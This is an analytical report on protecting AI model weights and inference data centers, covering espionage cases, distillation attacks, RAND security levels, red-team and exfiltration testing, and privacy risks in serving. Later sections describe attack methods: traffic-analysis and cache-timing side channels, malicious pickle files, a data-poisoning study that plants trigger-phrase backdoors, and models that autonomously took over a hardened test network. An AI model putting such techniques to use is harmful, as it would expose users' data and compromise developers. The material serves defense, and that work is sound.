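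A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge let only the trade-secret convictions stand, finding that the evidence didn't show that Ding had known or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The remaining convictions are for an insider's theft of trade secrets, although people often cite the case as proof of Chinese state espionage. The difference matters less to the company that loses the secrets than to a prosecutor, since a foreign state can use what an employee took for private gain.

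On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, and the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of using a device to intercept conversations. The case involved no model weights and, at first, no files, but according to the complaint, executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans in that room, which the engineer was not authorized to enter.

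It remains unclear whether a government was behind it, and no court has yet tested the allegations. As of October 18, prosecutors had not charged the engineer with foreign espionage or said whether he had acted alone, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reported that prosecutors later told the court he had planned to fly to Saudi Arabia. They also alleged that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought his wife's and son's plane tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). By late November, they were also alleging that he had ties to the Saudi government, had uploaded files to Dropbox and had photographed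 confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

If the allegations are true, the case illustrates what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had found a few months earlier. They extended RAND's list to 44 routes for stealing algorithmic insights, six of them specific to knowledge that people can pass on in conversation or reveal on a screen. These include questioning employees under a pretext, recruiting former staff and looking over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts in their workshop consistently named human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as their top concern.

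The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that AI firms such as OpenAI now train employees in counterintelligence, including how to recognize seduction by a spy. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports that in November 2026 US intelligence warned that China was mobilizing its government, private companies and citizens to obtain AI and chip technology through hacking and such "honey traps". The warning is evidence of what officials believe, but it is hard to assess without knowing the cases it is based on.

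### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without breaking in, by training another model on its answers (distillation). The new model has its own weights but gains some of the original's abilities.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation attacks. The targets were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Next Web reported that the six companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, described the aim as capturing the way a model reasons as well as its outputs.

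In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Developers everywhere do distill their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice isn't in itself illegal. The American complaint is about fake accounts and breaches of contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the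 gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Guards, encryption and isolated networks do almost nothing against distillation, because the attacker sends questions and receives answers through the same service as any customer. A developer can better defend against it by verifying who its customers are, looking for groups of accounts that behave alike, and showing less of the model's reasoning. The operator of an open-weight model can ignore distillation because the weights are already public.

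In 2024, RAND's experts gave distillation a score of only 2 for criminal groups and standard state operations, and 3 for top-priority state operations. They noted that these scores could change very rapidly. If the three agencies are right, ordinary companies now distill models routinely, which suggests that the scores for other AI-specific routes should also be reassessed. But a distilled copy is usually weaker than its source, so distillation reduces the incentive to steal weights without removing it.

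### What a thief can do with stolen weights

To use stolen weights, a thief needs accelerators, the model's architecture and software to run it. The architecture and software are smaller obstacles than the accelerators. Even if the weights don't reveal the architecture, the servers that hold them also run code written for it, so an intruder who can copy the weights may be able to copy the code too. Public serving software supports most common designs, but skilled engineers would need some time to adapt a closed model that has an unusual design or was built for its developer's own chips. Documents like those Ding took from Google would help them.

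The number of accelerators depends on how much the thief wants to use the model. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, is a reasonable stand-in for a closed model. An Nvidia H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so

1,560 ÷ 141 = 11.1

and the weights alone need 12 of them. Two standard servers with eight accelerators each would hold the model and leave room for the key-value cache. A criminal syndicate could rent that, and it would be enough to run an unrestricted hacking assistant.

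Governments with plenty of chips could use the weights more widely, but a state that is short of them may gain more in proportion. Suppose that such a state has 100,000 suitable accelerators and would need half of them for four months to train a comparable model. Stealing one saves

50,000 × 4 = 200,000 accelerator-months

which is enough to run 1,000 copies on 16 accelerators each for a full year. A thousand copies could do a lot of hacking, weapons research or AI research. They would be of little use for a national chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because there the chips needed for inference would still be the limit. The theft is therefore worth most to such a state for uses that need the best available model but not very many copies of it.

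The example assumes that the state already knows how to train such a model. If it doesn't, the weights are worth more than the chips they save. They are also an ideal teacher for distillation, since the thief can query the model without limits or monitoring. But a stolen model doesn't improve by itself, so newer models will eventually overtake it.

Stolen methods could be worth more over a longer period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain per year. If a state one year behind in methods could steal the whole difference, it could train every later model as if it had roughly three times as many chips. Much of that progress came from published research, so the secret part is smaller, but a state that can't buy more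 chips has a particularly strong reason to steal it.

### How AI lowers the cost of an attack

RAND defined its attacker classes by people, time and money, and AI changes how much an attacker can do with each. In December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, a test of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in. Both models took it over without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the network. A model had first beaten AISI's small, weakly defended network only that April.

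The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, well within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 amateur, for work that would fall in a much higher class on RAND's scale. But the conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that an ordinary OpenAI customer would run into. No defenders were watching the network, whereas a real company would have people and software looking for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

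Criminals' use of AI has so far been less impressive. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not otherwise new, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

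These two findings differ mostly because of who can use the best models without safeguards, and that difference may not last. If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones at hacking, a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would be free to download in the spring of 2027. An attacker who stole a frontier model would have the same ability immediately, and could use it to help break into another developer.

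RAND's scores for the lower classes of attacker are probably now too low for digital work, such as finding software flaws or widening access after a first break-in, because AI helps with these tasks. AI does less to help a spy get hired or plant a recorder in a meeting room. The developer of a closed frontier model can at least use the model to test its own network before outsiders have access to the model.

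## Setting the security level

A developer that decides to protect a model's weights must also decide how strong the protection should be. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should withstand. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop OC3 attackers, meaning criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures its experts thought such a system would need.

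"SL3" can mean that syndicates and insiders would fail to steal a company's weights, or only that the company has put in place every measure on the SL3 list. RAND offered the lists as a starting point, not a complete standard, and a company could put in place everything on one and still have its weights stolen.

### What each level adds

Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives a selection of what is new at each.

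| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Some measures that first appear |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Dedicated machines for weights, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat program |
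| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, attempts to steal the company's own weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, very few trusted suppliers |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, which consist of good practice that many organizations already follow. Even so, SL2 rules out storing weights on local devices. The copies that Thiergart said some researchers still kept on laptops in 2025 would have held a company below SL2, however much it had spent on its data centers. A thief needs only one copy, so

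level of a model = lowest level of any system that holds a full copy

The same goes for routes of attack. Excellent software security doesn't make up for an employee who will take a bribe.

At SL3, the defender must assume the attacker already has a way in, either as an employee or through a flaw the software's makers don't know about. The company therefore cuts the number of people who can read the weights and gives everyone else an interface that lets them use the model without copying it. For example, a researcher can study a model's answers by sending it prompts, without access to the weights.

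SL4 no longer relies on software at the most critical points. An intruder who controls a server can switch off a program that limits how much data the server sends, so at SL4 separate hardware enforces the limit. SL4 is also the first level to include confidential computing, the use of trusted execution environments. RAND warned that SL4 reduces productivity and convenience significantly more than SL3 does and may change how operators set up their data centers.

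RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers are independent and an attacker has probability p of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all n is pⁿ. An attacker who gets through each layer half the time would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent and eight layers 0.4 percent. A state that gets through each layer 90 percent of the time would get through all eight 43 percent of the time. The 50 and 90 percent figures are invented. If all eight layers rely on the same administrators' network, they are not independent, and an intruder who takes over that network may have only one layer to get through.

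### Matching models to levels

RAND doesn't specify which security level each model needs. The SL5 Standard does specify one for the most dangerous models, and RAND and Thiergart both exclude models whose weights are public. The rest of this table is inferred from who is likely to attack and what they would gain.

| Model | Level for its weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model, such as one close to automating AI research | SL5 | Source: Thiergart and colleagues |
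| Other closed frontier model | SL4, with SL3 as a stopgap | Inferred: the developer should expect standard state operations |
| Closed sub-frontier model that still leads public models in a dangerous ability | SL3 | Inferred: a smaller prize, but still useful to criminals |
| Closed sub-frontier model with a public equal in every dangerous ability | SL2 | Inferred: an ordinary trade secret |
| Private fine-tune of an open-weight model | SL2, or higher if training added a dangerous ability | Inferred |
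| Model awaiting open release | Same as a closed model of equal ability, until release | Inferred: the developer may still cancel |
| Open-weight model | None | Source: RAND and Thiergart |

The second row is the most debatable. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, which would make SL4 a waste of money. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, complained that Google DeepMind's published plan set only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates, which would be interested in such a model.

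"None" in the last row applies only to the weights. Operators of open-weight models can still use much of the SL1 and SL2 lists to protect everything else they hold. If open and closed models share a building, the shared parts need the highest security level that any model there requires.

A high security level for model weights also doesn't imply a high level for algorithmic insights. RAND's later study of those insights uses a separate five-level scale, matched to the same five attacker classes.

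### Where developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on outside security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), another account of the same report, puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the two companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither fully met SL3 and that even SL3 was well short of what they would need against China.

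Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider can't easily tell whether a company's monitoring works or who can open which file. But Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 supports the assessments. According to Faisal, it described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic also wrote in it that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and that no frontier developer met the standard.

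RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as syndicates, so a company that excludes more sophisticated insiders can't claim to meet all of SL3. "At or just below SL3" therefore looks believable for Anthropic even without the anonymous sources. The public evidence for OpenAI is thinner.

Anthropic also has its own scale, whose level names are easily confused with RAND's. In May 2025 it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). ASL-3 combines safeguards against misuse with security for the weights, and meeting it isn't the same as meeting RAND's SL3.

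According to Nevo, OpenAI's April 2025 framework didn't commit the company to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI has since begun rewriting it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies of this kind. These policies set out what a developer will do once a model becomes dangerous enough, so they don't show what it has already done.

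### Checking a claim

An auditor can compare a company's systems with a benchmark item by item. To check that weights exist only on approved servers, for instance, the auditor needs to search the company's storage, read its access logs and interview the staff who move the files. Such an audit finds missing measures if the company lets the auditor see everything, though it is much worse at finding measures that exist but don't work.

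A red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, can find those. At SL3, RAND asks for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and a brief that includes attacks by insiders. At SL4, the testers also need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. Nevo wants the US government itself to red-team strategically important AI systems every quarter. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would lead these exercises because commercial testers can't reproduce some state techniques. The exercises would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials.

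Defenders can learn a lot from successful break-ins. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. Model weights should have further layers of protection, so breaking into a company doesn't mean reaching its weights. But RAND's OC3 allows for ten experienced professionals, so three people shouldn't have been able to enter a company near SL3 this easily.

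A failed attack is weaker evidence. Suppose that each of Nevo's quarterly exercises amounts to one serious attempt on the weights, and that all four in a year fail. If the true chance of success were 53 percent per attempt, four failures in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time:

0.47⁴ = 0.049

Even if every exercise in a year fails to breach security, the results therefore can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that an attack of the same strength would succeed more than half the time. Getting the upper limit on the success rate below 10 percent would take 29 failures in a row. No exercise comes close to the size of an OC5 operation, so nobody can test a claim of SL5 directly.

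Exfiltration tests are narrower and measure how much of the weights an attacker could take before someone stops the transfer. RAND's SL4 list includes both automated and manual attempts to get the weights out. A tester could put a decoy file with the same size and format as the real weights in the same storage, log in with an ordinary engineer's permissions and try to move the file outside. If 15 gigabytes of a 1.5-terabyte decoy get out, a real thief would have 1 percent of the model. If the whole file gets out over a weekend, the company isn't at SL4, regardless of what an audit found.

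The credibility of a developer's stated security level depends on who checked it, what access they had, and whether anyone tried to steal the model weights. No public evidence shows that either OpenAI or Anthropic has passed a test of this kind at SL3.

### The state of standards

Security levels would be more useful to buyers and regulators if each had an agreed standard. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found no standard specifically for AI data centers. It recommended writing one in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection from capable states. Governments could then require a given level when they buy AI services or approve chip exports, and companies could prove their security to insurers and customers.

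*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, examined where existing standards fall short. It covered the most widely used ones, including NIST's general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. FAI found them effective for the ordinary data centers their authors had in mind, but with gaps when applied to AI training:

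- They rely on inspecting traffic as it enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, at volumes that ordinary inspection tools can't handle, over links that have no inspection points.
- They don't do enough to protect checkpoints, the saved states from which a long training run can restart. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model.
- They underrate the management systems, through which one break-in can spread across a whole cluster.
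- They rarely ask for enough protection against emanations, the stray signals from which a nearby spy can recover data, except at classified sites.

FAI limited its analysis to training sites with one owner and one tenant, so operators of inference sites can't adopt it unchanged. The gaps in management systems and emanations clearly apply to inference sites too. An inference site normally holds only finished models, so checkpoints are less of a concern. Its customers are connected all day, which makes traffic in and out more important.

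These gaps also affect RAND's levels, which build on the same general standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST's SP 800-171, and SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services. A certificate for either standard shows that a company has met part of the corresponding level's requirements. To address the gaps, FAI proposes an overlay, a set of additions and changes that adapts a general catalog of controls to one use. It would start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems.

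NIST has begun its own standard with SP 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson. NIST published it in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, describes the main threats and gives basic recommendations, but it doesn't define security levels, so operators can't use it to decide how much security is enough. It covers only the computing environment (access, management, computation and data storage). A related initiative will cover the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff.

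That leaves out many routes a state would use. The draft discusses insiders and tampered components as threats to the computers, but an operator who followed it perfectly could still leave a back door unguarded or hire a spy.

The draft is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects the final version may end up in government contracts, as SP 800-53 did. The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners but focuses mostly on operators. A cloud company that rents machines to a developer should therefore pay attention to the draft even if it never builds a model.

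RAND is working on a standard for SL3. NIST's (2026) program for a July meeting lists a presentation on it by Jair Aguirre of RAND, in the same session as talks on SP 800-239 and the SL5 Standard. SL3 is a sensible place to start because the leading companies are close to it, more kinds of model need it than need SL5, and a red team can test it at a realistic cost.

### The dispute over SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 wasn't yet possible. Off-the-shelf products and standard practice couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and some of the measures on the SL5 list still had to be developed. But RAND had kept anything that needed novel research off the list, so it saw the remaining obstacles as engineering, time and money.

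Nevo therefore wants to start early. In his essay he proposes a two-to-three-year national effort, beginning with a study of what such a data center would require and whether existing sites could be converted. Small pilot sites would follow, running inference but not the main training of models. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them.

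The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, has a similar plan. It wants US developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group expects that, without a special effort, AI will be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets a target of 2028 or 2029. RAND has also changed its 2024 position. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for purpose-built SL5 sites, so the argument is now more about whether such sites would withstand attacks and whether companies would accept them, and less about whether anyone can draw up a plan.

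Some of the experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 report thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. This objection is strongest for inference. Under RAND's SL5 list, the weights are cut off from every outside network "except for production use", but an inference data center exists for production use and can't close its connection to customers. RAND said that serving customers at SL5 needed more research and development.

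Supporters can reply that this connection can be built to carry very little data, because an answer is tiny compared with a weights file. RAND's experts also argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

RAND defines SL5 more modestly than the argument suggests. It says systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. A skeptic who expects a determined state to succeed eventually may still accept that definition. Forcing a government to spend years and up to $1 billion on one theft is worth a lot, especially if open models have matched the stolen one by the time the operation succeeds.

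The objection that strict security slows a developer down is harder to answer. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. At SL5, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in production. A developer that accepts such rules while its rivals don't will fall behind, and Nevo concedes that this competition discourages investment in security.

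He answers that preparing for SL5 doesn't slow anyone down, because companies can develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. This is a good argument for starting, but it only postpones the conflict. A company would have to adopt SL5 just as its models were becoming able to automate research, when a few months' delay would hurt it most. It seems unlikely to do so voluntarily unless its rivals have to do the same.

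The cost also looks different depending on who is counting. Suppose that an SL5 program costs $20 billion, the low end of "tens of billions", and lowers the chance of a theft by 50 percentage points. It pays for itself if a theft would do at least

$20 billion ÷ 0.5 = $40 billion

of harm. The hacking model in the earlier example, with an expected loss of $60 million, is nowhere near that. A model that could give a rival state the lead in AI research, or help someone start a pandemic, could easily exceed it. The threshold is probably too high, since the $20 billion would also buy a working data center that someone might have built anyway.

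As in that example, most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility, not a private business decision. This is right for SL5, because no company can match an intelligence service alone, and RAND thought reaching that level would probably require the national security community's help.

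### Choosing before construction

RAND generally advises companies to get one level working well before paying for the next. But it advises a company that has to climb several levels within a few years to identify the higher-level measures that take a long time to implement and start on them immediately. Most of these involve facilities, hardware and workforce, so the first version of the SL5 Standard, which has 43 controls, concentrates on those areas.

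In the table, the levels come from RAND's lists, and the last column is inferred.

| Measure | First appears at | Adding it to a working site |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login, logging, approval by several people | SL1 to SL3 | Practical, since it takes only software and procedures |
| Insider-threat program | SL3, stricter at SL4 | Practical but slow, since the operator has to hire and train people |
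| Hardware limits on outgoing data | SL4 | Practical if the weights' network has few exits, otherwise a rewiring job |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Practical only if the installed chips support it |
| Shielding against emanations | SL4, stronger at SL5 | Difficult, and may mean rebuilding rooms |
| Hardware only from highly trusted suppliers | SL5 | Means replacing equipment that the operator has already bought |

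In their slides for *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) conclude that converting a general-purpose data center by adding controls "has limited upside". They favor a site built for one purpose, like a factory, with fixed software, tight limits on what people bring in and very few staff inside. Nevo is more open to conversion, since his feasibility study would include a search for existing sites worth upgrading. The two positions are compatible if conversion works up to about SL4 and only SL5 needs a new building, but nobody has yet shown the highest level a converted site can reach.

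An operator planning a site also has to choose a security level for models that don't exist yet. A data center that opens in 2029 will host new models for years, and the most dangerous of them determines the level it needs. Building everything to SL5 would waste money if no model there ever needs that level. It is cheaper to install at the start what is hard to add later, such as shielded rooms, separate cabling for the weights and chips that support confidential computing, and to introduce the stricter working rules only when a model needs them. The Task Force's figure of three to six months makes sense only for an operator that has already installed these features.

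## The protections every facility needs, even with open models only

A company that serves only Kimi K3 and other downloadable models mostly needs the ordinary good practices on RAND's SL1 and SL2 lists. It also faces some risks specific to AI, because serving software shares hardware between customers and sends out answers a few words at a time.

### Keeping customers' data apart

Sharing machines between customers keeps inference cheap, but it causes many of the privacy problems. Guo and Tomlinson describe data centers that split single accelerators into fractions for different tenants. Each tenant's software often runs in a container or virtual machine, which is meant to keep it from accessing anything outside. An attacker who breaks out can reach the host machine or another tenant's memory. Even without breaking out, a tenant may be able to read what the previous job left in an accelerator's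 memory if nobody properly cleared it.

An operator can avoid most of this by clearing memory between jobs and giving customers with sensitive data their own accelerators or servers. But a customer who rents a whole server and has full control of it may be able to plant code in its firmware, the low-level software that starts it up. That code can survive a new operating system and even a new hard drive, so the operator has to check the firmware before the next customer gets the server. A hardware root of trust, a security component that nobody can alter, does this at startup by verifying software before it runs.

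Many services also look up company documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. If a company's assistant can search every personnel file, an employee who isn't allowed to open a colleague's salary record might get the figure by asking the assistant. Telling the model to refuse isn't reliable, because users can often get a model to ignore its instructions. Running the search with the permissions of the person asking is safer, because the salary record then never reaches the model. Guo and Tomlinson likewise argue that models can't solve this kind of problem alone and that the data center needs access controls around them.

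Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording users' queries and the model's answers to help detect attacks, but every log is another copy of the customers' secrets. One of their main reasons for logging is to catch distillation, which doesn't matter when the weights are public. An open-model operator can therefore keep the full text for only a few days, encrypted and accessible to very few staff, and keep only account names and token counts for longer. Some customers are legally required to keep more. Customers who don't trust the operator's administrators can ask for trusted execution environments, which hide prompts from those administrators while the model is running.

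### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words of a prompt and its answer from someone watching the network, but it doesn't hide how much data passes or when. With the encryption that websites normally use,

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a small constant

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending tokens as soon as the model produces them. Packet sizes therefore vary with word length, and the gaps between packets show how fast the model was working. An internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi can record both.

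In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much an eavesdropper could learn this way from 28 commercially available models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. On a scale where 100 percent means finding every such conversation without a false alarm, the attack scored above 98 percent for 17 of the models.

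They also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of these conversations with no false alarms. The experiment is too small to establish that. Even if an attack raised no false alarm on any of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as

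3 ÷ 11,716 = 0.026 percent

That would mean 2.6 false alarms among 10,000 innocent conversations and at most 0.2 correct alarms, so only about 7 percent of the alarms might be right. The attack is a more certain threat to someone the eavesdropper already suspects, because that person is more likely to have the conversations the eavesdropper is looking for.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on ten models downloaded from Hugging Face. The researchers sent 60 prompts to each model 100 times, for 60,000 conversations in all. Their classifier used the encrypted traffic to sort prompts into six categories, such as summarizing or writing code, and was right 76.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 17 percent for guessing. It also identified which model was answering with 97.7 percent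 accuracy, though an operator of open models rarely needs to hide that. When several AI agents worked together on a task, the researchers could use the traffic to identify which of ten kinds of task it was, with up to 90.7 percent accuracy.

In these laboratory tests, the eavesdropper knew all the possible categories in advance and could tell exactly where each conversation began and ended. With only ten prompts per category, the classifier may have learned to recognize particular prompts as much as the category. A busy commercial service probably leaks less, but both studies found a leak using different models and methods.

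McDonald and Bar Or tried three defenses: adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and injecting extra packets. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models resisted better than most, possibly because they send tokens in larger batches. The attack scored 82 to 84 percent against Gemini and 71 to 78 percent against Nova. An operator can go further by holding back the answer until it is complete and padding it to one of a few fixed sizes. An eavesdropper would then learn only the rough length and the total time. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait 10 seconds for a 500-token answer. That delay is annoying in a conversation but doesn't matter for invoices processed overnight.

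Other attacks need no access to the network. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, includes attacks that measure how long the server takes to respond. One kind exploits the key-value cache, which lets a server avoid reprocessing recent text. An attacker who shares a server with a law firm could send several versions of the opening of a likely contract, each naming a different company. If the server responds noticeably faster to one version, someone on that server has probably just submitted the same text.

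Giving each customer a separate cache stops this attack. Each customer can still reuse its own earlier work, and the operator can safely keep a shared cache for text that isn't secret, such as the standard instructions at the start of every conversation. The operator loses only the savings from overlaps between customers' private text, and those savings should be small.

### Checking a downloaded model

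Someone can tamper with a downloadable model at several points. Files in older formats based on Python's "pickle" system can contain a program that runs when the server opens them. Someone may have changed the model's weights after the developer published them. The developer's training may also have left a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

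The basic defense is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make an altered file that matches the original's. Hashing is also cheap. At 2 gigabytes per second, checking all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 takes

1,560 ÷ 2 = 780 seconds

or 13 minutes. A digital signature adds proof that whoever published the file or its hash held the developer's secret key. This helps because an intruder who can replace a file on a download site may be able to replace the hash printed beside it.

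| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the hash after download | Damaged files and altered copies | A file and hash that an intruder replaced together |
| Verifying the developer's signature | Replacements by anyone without the developer's key | A stolen key, a hijacked release process, a backdoor from training |
| Checking the hash again at loading | Changes in the operator's own storage | Changes in memory after loading |
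| Accepting only file formats that hold no code | Programs hidden in the weights file | Harmful behavior in the weights, and code that comes with them |
| Running test prompts with known answers | The wrong model, faulty chips, crude damage | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test |

Many operators use models that a third party has converted to a smaller number format, such as the Kimi K3 copy described earlier. A converted copy's hash can't match the developer's, so checking it proves only that the operator has what the converter published. An operator that wants assurance that its copy comes from the developer's original should download that original, verify it and do the conversion itself.

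A hijacked release process can also defeat signatures. On May 11, 2026, attackers took over the release system of TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building websites, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. According to *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)* (hari7261, 2026), the packages came with valid-looking records of where they had been built because the attackers had used the project's own release system. According to public reports four days later, the danger had passed. A facility that waits a week or two before installing routine updates would have avoided the malicious versions, but it should install urgent security fixes sooner.

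Attackers have also targeted AI software. Guo and Tomlinson cite torchtriton, a malicious package used in December 2022 against PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building and running models. Operators therefore need to record the exact version of each package they run and check those files as they check the model.

A hash check cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer calculated the hash. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed about the same even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish when a prompt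 contained the trigger phrase.

That backdoor was harmless, and the models were tiny next to Kimi K3, so the result doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a leading model sabotage its users. But it does mean that an attacker may not need to control a large share of the training data. Testing is unlikely to find the trigger by luck. If it consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are

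100,000³ = 10¹⁵

possibilities, and a million random tests would have a one-in-a-billion chance of including it.

An operator that can't rule out a backdoor in a model can still limit the damage by giving the model only the permissions its task requires. A model that summarizes contracts, for example, doesn't need to send email or run programs. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked detailed, auditable permissions for AI agents as the third most important area of work in AI security. Such permissions also help when a model makes an ordinary mistake.

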